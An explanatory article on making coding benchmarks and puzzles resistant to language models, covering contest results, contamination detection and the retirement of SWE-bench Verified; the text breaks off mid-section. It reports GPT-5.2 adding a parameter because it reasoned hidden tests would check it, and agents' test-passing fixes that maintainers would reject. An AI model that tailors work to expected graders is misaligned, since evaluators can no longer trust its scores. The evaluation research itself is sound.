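# Can coding benchmarks and programming puzzles be made resistant to language models?

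## What these tests are for, and what resistance means

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use it to compare language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request. Programming contests, puzzle calendars and hiring tests use similar tasks to rank, teach or entertain people. Benchmarks and contests stop being useful when a model has already seen the answers or can solve any problem the setters write. Setters have responded with secret problems, new problems, problems that models fail, unfamiliar designs and stricter rules, all of which have drawbacks.

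Programming contest problems can be hard even for strong programmers. On 21 November 2026, Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests, gave 519 of its higher-rated members two hours to solve seven problems. Problem E2 described a two-player game in which each player has pieces of various sizes and may use one to strike an opposing piece. The smaller piece is removed, or both are if they are equal. Whoever runs out of pieces first loses, and the program must determine who wins under perfect play. Eleven contestants submitted attempts at E2, and only the eventual winner of the round solved it, with ten minutes left.

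Five days later, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan pasted the same text into three models without internet access. According to its write-up on the NetEase portal, 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 minutes 31 seconds and Google's Gemini 4 Neon after 15 minutes 32 seconds. Both had found the same principle, which is to compare the largest piece on each side, then the number of pieces of that size, and to look further only if those tie. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with its tools switched off, returned no program, only a command to write a brute-force checker that it could not run.

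The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had only one problem to work on while the contestants had seven. Xinzhiyuan also didn't submit the programs to the Codeforces judge. It tested them on its own computer against a slow solver that could handle at most four pieces a side. Neither program made an error on ten thousand test cases, and the two agreed on six large inputs for which nobody had a reference answer.

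How much this matters depends on who is using the problem. Developers and evaluators who rank models need tasks on which models differ because of ability, not memory. E2 still has some use for them, at least until every model they want to compare can solve it. Contest organisers, teachers and employers want to find out what a particular person can do, or want that person to learn something or enjoy an evening. A model that can solve the problem does them no harm until somebody hands in its answer as their own. One set of puzzles can serve several of these purposes. Wastl (2026), who created the Advent of Code calendar, writes in *About* that people use it for interview preparation, company training and university coursework.

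The two groups often share their problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the official page of a Japanese championship, announces a match between the human finalists and an OpenAI agent as part of the contest. Padwal's *CodeGolf Bench* (2025) builds a benchmark from code.golf, a recreational site where people compete to write the shortest working program, and gives each model a percentile among the human players.

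### Three meanings of resistance

People call a test resistant to language models when the models have not seen the answer, when they cannot find it, or when supervision stops anyone from using them. A test can have any one of these properties without the others.

E2's only protection against the models was that they had not seen it. GPT-6.2 Astra's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, is 18 May 2026, six months before the contest, according to the Chinese reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) in *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了*. The reviewer adds that later stages of training can bring in somewhat newer knowledge, but OpenAI had released the model by 18 November, three days before the contest. That rules out contamination, the presence of test problems, their solutions or close equivalents in a model's training data. Two of the three models solved E2 anyway, and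 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics a specialised system outscored every human contestant on problems just as new, according to Ginsburg (2026) in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*.

Models can also fail problems whose solutions are public. APPS, a benchmark from 2021, took some of its problems from Codeforces. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) noted that more than ten public GitHub repositories contained solutions to Codeforces problems. This doesn't show which models had trained on those files, but early models solved so few APPS problems outright that its creators also reported the share of tests each program passed, to get a less noisy measure.

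This kind of difficulty does not last. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) took open problems from public optimisation libraries and gave each to a single agent with internet access. Some of the problems had remained unsolved through nine years of work on commercial solvers. The agent did better than any human-designed software, taking about half an hour per problem on average, and fully solved all ten of the open semidefinite problems (a class with constraints on matrices) in the trial. A few of the problems already had optimal solutions in the literature, but the rest had remained open only because they were hard.

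At the end of 2026 the strongest models beat the best human contest programmers. In July an OpenAI system solved all five problems of the AtCoder algorithm final, scoring 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). An OpenAI researcher said it could not have solved most of them six months earlier. The system also won the open-ended optimisation division, where the organisers had chosen a problem to suit humans (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). Any claim that a problem is too hard for models therefore needs a date. A June 2024 thesis quoted by Scott Logic (2024) found Advent of Code 2023 too difficult for them, but eighteen months later Claude solved the whole 2025 calendar for Ronacher (2025).

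Supervision keeps the model away from the candidate without changing what the model knows or can do. The clearest example comes from mathematics, where Canada used to set a take-home test, the Repêchage, as one possible route to its olympiad team. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports that the score needed to advance rose to a perfect mark for the first time, and that the test was then ended because of worries about cheating. He found performance at supervised tests more or less unaffected, although he thinks there is a solid argument that AI has solved the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bradford is a high school student describing what he has seen among contestants, not reporting a survey. But the mechanism hardly needs a survey, because a candidate without a device would gain nothing even if every model could solve the whole exam immediately.

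None of this helps someone who wants to rank models, because the model is then the one taking the test. An evaluator can cut the model's internet connection, as Xinzhiyuan did, but cannot exclude the model from the test.

### How a coding problem is scored

Nearly all of these tests judge a program by running it. The setter writes a problem statement, publishes a few sample inputs with correct outputs, and holds back a larger set of hidden tests, so that a program that only reproduces the samples fails. Some problems have many correct outputs. In one from the North America Championship of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC, 2026), the program hands out acorns to squirrels so that, after a round of thefts, each squirrel has as many as it started with. The judge accepts any distribution with that property, so it has to check for the property and cannot just compare the output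 with a stored answer.

Hidden tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought of. For a round in December 2025, Codeforces (2025) announced preliminary tests during the contest, followed by twelve hours of open "hacks", in which participants look for inputs that break accepted solutions. All accepted solutions would then be judged again. Benchmarks have the same weakness but seldom have many people motivated to expose it. *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark of recent informatics olympiad problems, cites weak tests and leaked examples as reasons to doubt earlier results.

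A time limit makes a correct but slow program count as wrong. Problem D of the November round starts from a string of up to 100,000 letters. The program must form every rotation of the string, rearrange the letters of each rotation by one fixed pattern, and find the two results that share the longest opening. Checking every pair would take about five billion comparisons of long strings, which would take longer than the contest, so the time limit tests whether the solver has found a better method. All three models found the same one in seven to nine minutes, and 58 contestants had solved D by the end. Memory limits work the same way. One ICPC problem allows five seconds and two gigabytes.

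Scoring rules vary more widely. In the AtCoder algorithm final, a solved problem earns between 900 and 2,500 points and an unsolved one earns none. Ties go to the faster contestant, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt. Informatics olympiads give partial credit to programs that solve only the easier cases. A heuristic contest sets an optimisation problem whose perfect answer is out of reach and scores each solution on its quality. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists a single problem and allows free resubmission after a five-minute wait.

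Partial credit can mislead, because a program that prints "no" for every yes-or-no question may pass half the tests without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues avoided measuring their own model by the share of tests it passed.

With models there is also the number of attempts to settle, because a model can write a different program each time. The usual figure is pass@1, the share of problems solved when the evaluator scores one generated solution per problem. Its generalisation, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k solutions passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating a larger number n of solutions for each problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

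pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn at random are all wrong. If 3 of 10 solutions are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts.

### HumanEval, saturation and what a score means

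Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced this estimator along with HumanEval, a benchmark they used to measure Codex, an early code-writing model. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python tasks, each with a description in English and an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote all the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contained many solutions to existing contest problems, and a copied problem might have measured only recall. They noted that writing tasks by hand did not guarantee that they were novel. They then released the whole set on GitHub.

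The tasks look modest today. One is to add 1 to every number in a list, which Codex passed on a single attempt with probability 0.9. The probability was 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions and 0.005 for undoing a shuffle that rotates letters in groups of three. Over the whole set, Codex reached a pass@1 of 28.8%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-J and 0% for GPT-3. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%, but that figure assumes someone can pick out the working program. For a further-trained version, at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, while the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability passed on 44.5%.

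HumanEval has long been saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) charts the rise in pass@1, and by May 2025 Padwal was writing about the benchmark's saturation as a past event. The last few points carry no information because each of the 164 tasks is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so models at 97% and 98% differ by one or two tasks, while the sampling error on a score of 97% is about 1.3 points.

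A saturated test has lost discrimination, the capacity to separate stronger from weaker test-takers. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, provides a recent example in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It replaced one version of its benchmark with a harder one and published scores for six models on both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
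| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models' scores spanned only 7.6 points on the older version, even though it was nowhere near saturation, compared with 21.6 points on the newer one. The ranking also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third place to last, so the newer version is harder and also measures something slightly different.

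Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score reflects the ability its makers say it measures. A high percentile in code golf reflects a talent for writing short programs, but it is little evidence that a colleague could maintain them. Cognition thinks most coding benchmarks miss what still goes wrong in practice: models misjudge what the user wants, break unwritten constraints, and overlook the later consequences of a change. It therefore grades solutions against a weighted list of criteria and gives a zero to any that fails an essential one. E2 could not reveal any of these faults because its statement spells out every rule. The Repêchage had a different validity problem, since the selectors could no longer tell from a perfect paper whether the candidate or a model had done the mathematics.

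## How published problems reach models, and how that is detected

Language models learn first from a huge body of text, much of it scraped from the web, and then from smaller sets of worked examples in a stage called post-training. A published programming problem can enter the training data at either stage, and it may no longer look like the original.

### Routes into training data

The most obvious route is the page where the problem first appeared. After a Codeforces round ends, the site publishes the contestants' solutions and the test cases, and the setters usually add an editorial explaining the intended method. *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, an article on the news site PPC Land, describes a benchmark whose makers collect each problem as its contest starts, before solutions, hints and discussions appear online.

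Programmers keep their solutions in public GitHub repositories, sometimes without the problem statement. When the statement is missing, searching the training data for it will not detect the exposure, as Roberts, Thakur and colleagues point out in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a study of contamination in GPT-4 and other models. People also translate and retell problems. Xinzhiyuan's article on problem E2 explains in Chinese how to tell who wins, so a future model could learn the answer without seeing the English statement.

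Test creators have little control over whether their problems end up in training data. The team behind one evaluation suite asked OpenAI to exclude its test data, but copies hosted by others could still be included, according to *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay on the release of GPT-4. Marker strings in the files of another benchmark, BIG-Bench, did not keep it out of GPT-4's training data.

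Some duplicates arise without anyone copying the benchmark. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) note in *TRACER* that benchmarks and post-training sets are often built from the same tutorials, contests and repositories. The same task can then appear in both with different wording, slightly different constraints or another input format.

Developers also use models to write training examples. If the model that writes them has learned a benchmark problem, it can pass a version on to a new model, even if the new model's developers carefully removed the original. Deliberate rewording adds to this spread. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that developers now often produce reworded duplicates of existing data on a large scale.

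### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose a model has seen a share c of a benchmark's problems. It solves the seen ones at a rate m and the unseen ones at a rate p. Its score is then

observed score = c·m + (1 − c)·p

With c = 0.3, m = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the seen problems contribute 0.285 and the unseen ones 0.35, so a model with a true rate of 50% scores 63.5%. The surplus is c·(m − p), or 13.5 percentage points. Weak models gain more than strong ones, since the same exposure adds 22.5 points when p = 0.2 but only 1.5 when p = 0.9.

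If all the models in a comparison have the same c and m, they still rank in the correct order, but the gaps between their scores shrink to 1 − c of their true size. Unequal exposure can reverse the order. A model that has seen none of the problems and solves 60% of them would rank below the model in the example, whose true solve rate is 50%.

The value of m can be far below 0.95. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested two models on 315 Codeforces problems older than either model's training cutoff, and they acknowledge that their scores mix retrieval with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given one attempt and a tight limit on answer length, solved 91.4% of the easy problems but only 28.6% of the hard ones. Solutions to most of the hard problems had presumably been online for years.

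Outsiders rarely know c or m for a commercial model, so they can't calculate p from its score. The formula also assumes that training on some problems doesn't change the success rate on the others, but experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues contradict this.

### Searching the training data

A developer with access to the training data can search it for the test problems. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training documents, then took three random 50-character pieces of each question. If any piece appeared in a training document, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated and recalculated the score without it. For the earlier GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both.

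*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls the 50-character method brittle because it would miss a problem whose names and numbers had changed. The essay suggests comparing embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. This catches rewording, but somebody has to decide how similar is too similar, and the essay acknowledges that there is no objective answer.

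Outsiders can do either kind of search only if the developer publishes the training data, which few do. The other methods try to infer contamination from the model's behavior.

### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

In March 2023 the machine-learning engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten of the easy Codeforces problems he tested from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021. If age had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. The two groups of problems could still have differed in other ways, such as difficulty within the easy category.

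The essay then narrowed the gap to days. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of the ones tested from after 12 September. OpenAI's published Codeforces result was unaffected because the company had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly.

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, the first version of their study, Roberts and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on a larger scale, as a natural experiment. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They counted each problem's mentions on GitHub as a rough measure of how often the model might have seen it, then estimated how those mentions and the problem's difficulty related to the share of test cases the model's program passed.

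Before the training cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions was associated with a 4.5% increase in GPT-4's odds of passing a test case. After the cutoff, the association was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. This is better evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone, because harder problems could lower scores but would not remove the link with GitHub mentions. The mix of topics and difficulty ratings did not change significantly between the two periods, though a hidden factor remains possible. The effect per unit is small, and the models failed harder problems more often in both periods, so copying alone did not determine what GPT-4 could solve.

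On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles with numerical answers, the models had to state the answer directly, without writing a program. For puzzles published before the cutoff, the association with GitHub mentions was much stronger for GPT-4, at 47.8%. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so puzzles published afterwards, so those puzzles can't show whether GitHub mentions still mattered.

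All of this concerns models from 2023, which could solve few unfamiliar contest problems. A weakness in the method became clear later. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models with cutoffs inside that period showed no drop on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and scored 2.2 points higher on them on average.

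The team then made simpler questions from papers in the same collection by blanking out terms in the abstracts. This time three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. On papers from an earlier study, three other models' scores dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Having a model rewrite problems also removed the drop on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated contest problems.

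So the absence of a drop doesn't show that the source material stayed out of training, because the question may no longer resemble what the model has stored. This is partly reassuring for anyone worried about inflated scores, since a memory the model can't use doesn't raise its score.

### Rewriting the problems

Rewriting can also serve as a test. If a model does worse on a problem after someone changes its story but not its mathematics, part of the original score probably came from recognising the text. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried this on 342 LiveCodeBench problems in *Beyond Retrieval*, while building a benchmark for code search.

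A model drafted the rewrites, replacing names, settings, objects and variable names. A problem about books on a shelf might become one about tools in a box. Purely numerical test cases did not change. People checked that the two versions of each problem were equivalent, and the team confirmed that programs passing the original tests also passed the new ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote one program per problem in each of five programming languages. The table gives pass@1 over all five languages.

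| Model and date of problems | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, September 2024 to January 2025 | 42.6% | 34.0% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, January to April 2025 | 37.6% | 31.1% | −6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2024 to January 2025 | 34.7% | 22.4% | −12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, January to April 2025 | 28.5% | 30.3% | +1.7 |

Xue and colleagues attribute the drops to memorization. They say Claude did no worse on the newer problems because those problems date from after January 2025, the point up to which its developer describes its knowledge as reliable. But they also report that Claude's training data runs to July 2025, later than every problem in the set. Gemini's nominal cutoff is also January 2025, but its score fell on the newer problems. The team takes this as a sign that Gemini's training data included problems right up to that cutoff,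 although the newer set runs to April.

The dates therefore fit the explanation only loosely. Both models lost more on the older set, so those rewrites may have been slightly harder to understand. The team also concedes that its checks removed some programs that had passed only because the original tests were weak, which would lower the rewritten scores even if the models had memorised nothing. Memorisation is still the most likely cause of a 12-point fall, but the size of the fall isn't a precise measure of it.

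### Asking the model what it remembers

A more direct approach is to ask for details that a model could have learned only in training. Given just the title of a Codeforces problem, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link came from memory. Models later reproduced the actual fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and this recall counted against the benchmark.

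Correctly recalling details of a problem is strong evidence that a model has seen it, but failing to recall them shows little. A model may have learned how to solve a problem without being able to name it, or know its title without knowing the solution. When Roberts and colleagues asked models for problem titles from the identification numbers, accuracy was unrelated to how often a problem was mentioned on GitHub, even for problems published before the training cutoff. The models were worse at recalling the topic labels of problems with more mentions, which the researchers suggest is because people seldom copy the labels along with the statement. Their recall test and their pass-rate test therefore gave conflicting results for the same problems.

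### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most thorough search for disguised duplicates, using Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its training data. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test problem, whatever the wording. They call training on such examples soft contamination. For example, one test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a commented function that does this by a different method.

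The team computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training text, about 260 gigabytes in total. It compared these with test problems from Codeforces and from MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python tasks. For each test problem, it drew a hundred candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of training examples. It then used a language model to check whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model to recheck those marked as duplicates.

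Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one. Checking only the closest match would have found a duplicate for just 28.4% of the Codeforces problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they looked at a limited number of candidates and only a sample of the earlier text. When they checked 190 pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which one task contains the other. It had also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Even a low rate of false positives matters, because one among a hundred candidates is enough to mark a problem as contaminated. The recheck should have removed many of these errors, but the true share for Codeforces could be above or below 76%.

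The usual filters would have caught few of the duplicates. GPT-4's 50-character check removes 6.5% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, all the filters the team tried remove 10.9% and 0.6%. Even exact copies had been missed in one of Olmo 3's post-training sets, which contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids. The Olmo developers have since corrected this.

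The team tested how such duplicates affect scores by splitting three benchmarks in half and training Olmo 3 further on copies of one half, some exact and others reworded or regenerated. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The team then tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark, to see whether any improvement carried over. The team used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark that sets reasoning problems in long stories.

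| Benchmark and training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
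| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworked solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the unseen half improved as much as the seen half. An evaluator who compared the two would have found no gap and concluded that nothing was wrong. In the inflation formula, p itself had risen from 66% to about 87%. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gains.

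Spiesberger and colleagues call generalization shallow when an improvement extends to the rest of the same benchmark but not to a related one. Their strongest evidence comes from MuSR, but Olmo 3 scores barely above chance on the related benchmark, so an improvement there might not show up. ZebraLogic paraphrases hardly raised the score, and a combination of three kinds of rewording lowered it by more than eight points.

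The one coding benchmark in this experiment doesn't fit the pattern. Training on reworked MBPP solutions raised the model's HumanEval score by 11.7 points, which may mean that the model became better at short Python tasks in general. The 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP problems is also uncertain, because the two scores being compared each have a standard error of about 3.4 points.

These amounts of duplication were artificially high, so the team ran another experiment at the rate it had estimated from MBPP, where about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated a given test problem. It trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, scores on the unseen mysteries were 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than after the same training without duplicates. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because training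 without duplicates lowered its score from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The rate is realistic for a single problem, but because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, one training example in twenty came from the MuSR family. Duplicates of Codeforces problems are common, but the team did not repeat the experiment with a coding benchmark, so it is still unknown how much soft contamination raises Codeforces scores.

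### Where ordinary learning ends

A student who practices on old contest problems isn't cheating, and arguably neither is a model trained on them. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a version of this argument, in which developers may want to train on every common task, and the resulting model could be very useful even if it generalizes only shallowly. They accept the point but want developers to disclose this kind of training, because people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that training and test data are separate. They also doubt that skill at filling the gaps between familiar problems always carries over to unfamiliar ones.

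Part of the disagreement comes from treating contamination as a yes-or-no matter. Di and colleagues instead sort pairs of tasks into four grades:

- **Functionally identical:** the solutions are interchangeable. One task asks for the maximum of a list of integers and the other for the largest number in an array.
- **Nearly identical:** one task is a minor variant, for example asking for the position of the maximum as well.
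- **Shared logic:** the goals differ but the core method is the same.
- **Unrelated:** the tasks have nothing meaningful in common.

The detection program TRACER first uses a language model to rewrite every task description in a standard format. It then uses embeddings to discard clearly unrelated pairs of tasks and accept near-certain duplicates, and a language model grades the remaining pairs. Finally, it drops trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because they are common in textbooks.

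Two of the researchers hand-labelled 540 pairs from three benchmarks and three post-training sets. With GPT-5 as the judge, TRACER reached an F1 score of 0.91 across the four grades. F1 combines precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found), and has a maximum of 1. When it only had to detect whether a pair overlapped at all, TRACER scored 0.92, compared with 0.57 for a text-matching method and 0.29 for an earlier detector that also used GPT-5.

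The earlier detector reported no false duplicates, but it found only 17% of the overlapping pairs. That figure is a little unfair, because almost half of those pairs shared only their logic, which a stricter definition would not count. But even if everything it found belonged to the two closest grades, it would have caught only about a third of the pairs in them. TRACER's errors came mostly from missing the idea that two tasks shared or from confusing neighbouring grades. Like any search, TRACER needs access to the training data.

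The two teams treat trivial tasks differently. Removing them cut TRACER's list of contaminated pairs by 18.6%. Spiesberger and colleagues keep them, which helps to explain how they find duplicates for all of MBPP. Knowing common beginner's exercises is part of knowing Python, and an exercise that appears in many tutorials would have duplicates in almost any large collection of code.

Which overlaps between training and test problems count as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. If a model has trained on a functionally identical task, even one worded differently, its score is not evidence that it solved something new. Training on problems that share only the underlying logic is usually acceptable, since contest problems are largely built from known techniques and recognising the right one is part of what a contest tests. When ranking models, the larger danger is that one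 has had more practice on the benchmark's kind of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing a second score from a related benchmark on which the model performs well above chance, because a gain on only one of the two suggests narrow practice.

Nobody outside the companies can directly compare how much closed models were exposed to published problems. The duplicates in Olmo 3's training data could be found because its developers had published the data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that its training was unusually contaminated.

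## Why SWE-bench Verified was retired

OpenAI and the creators of an earlier benchmark assembled SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard score in announcements of new coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had unfair tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

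### How a task is made and graded

A group at Princeton created the earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Jimenez (2023) and six co-authors introduced it with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue, which reports something broken or missing, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging. SWE-bench uses only merged pull requests that also added or changed tests.

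The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the human fix. After the model edits the code, the evaluator runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so it should show whether the issue is resolved. The other group passed both before and after, and is used to check whether the edit has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

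This procedure yields thousands of realistic tasks without anyone having to write them. But the original developer wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix, as OpenAI points out in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A different fix that is just as good may fail those tests.

In one early example, a user reported that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a solution had to warn that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. The user's report did not ask for a warning, and the model could not see the discussion.

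### How reviewers chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI uses the scikit-learn case in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) to explain why it cleaned up the benchmark. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to fail valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either measure.

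Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems eliminated 68.3% of the sample, leaving roughly 540 tasks. OpenAI included as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose within groups of tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

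Most of the remaining tasks were small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that annotators expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Fixes for the under-15-minute tasks changed five lines on average. Almost half of the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI warned at launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

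### The audit of February 2026

The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, more slowly than before. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

The engineers found material faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In 49 of them (35.5% of those audited), the tests were too narrow because they depended on details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too broad and checked for things the task description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

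A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can fail a model. In the issue, a user asks for the class diagrams drawn by a companion tool to reflect type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string appears as one. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model calls its function something else, Python reports an import error and stops before any diagram is tested.

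The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder on division by p. According to the issue, it misses the root 0 when the remainder is zero. The pull request fixed this and two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the issue about the missing root. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

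Three reviewers had passed each of these tasks in 2024. OpenAI's Olivia Watkins offered an explanation in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. She said the flaws in a test are much easier to see when you can compare it with a capable model's attempted solution. Few models could have produced such attempts in 2024.

Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate, between 5% and 10%. They started with 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers, but it also found faults in 59% of them, so the two groups may have used different standards for what counts as a fault. Neither group inspected a random sample of the benchmark.

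Tests can also be too lenient. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Lenient tests raise the score of every model that finds a partial fix, which is the opposite effect of the faults that OpenAI's audit found, since those lower the score of any model that doesn't know the original fix.

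### What the models remembered

The investigation into memorization began with a Django task whose tests use a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 added it anyway. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before answering, it wrote that such a parameter might have been introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code it was given might be older. It decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behavior.

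OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had learned about the change from Django's release notes. Any model trained on recent writing about Django could have learned how the code would later change without seeing SWE-bench, so removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not have helped. Mia Glaese, Watkins's colleague, said in the interview that OpenAI normally puts canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter out test files, into the evaluations it publishes, but that the original GitHub repositories contain none.

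GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, human fix and tests. It had 15 turns to try different prompts and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the most serious cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

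All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

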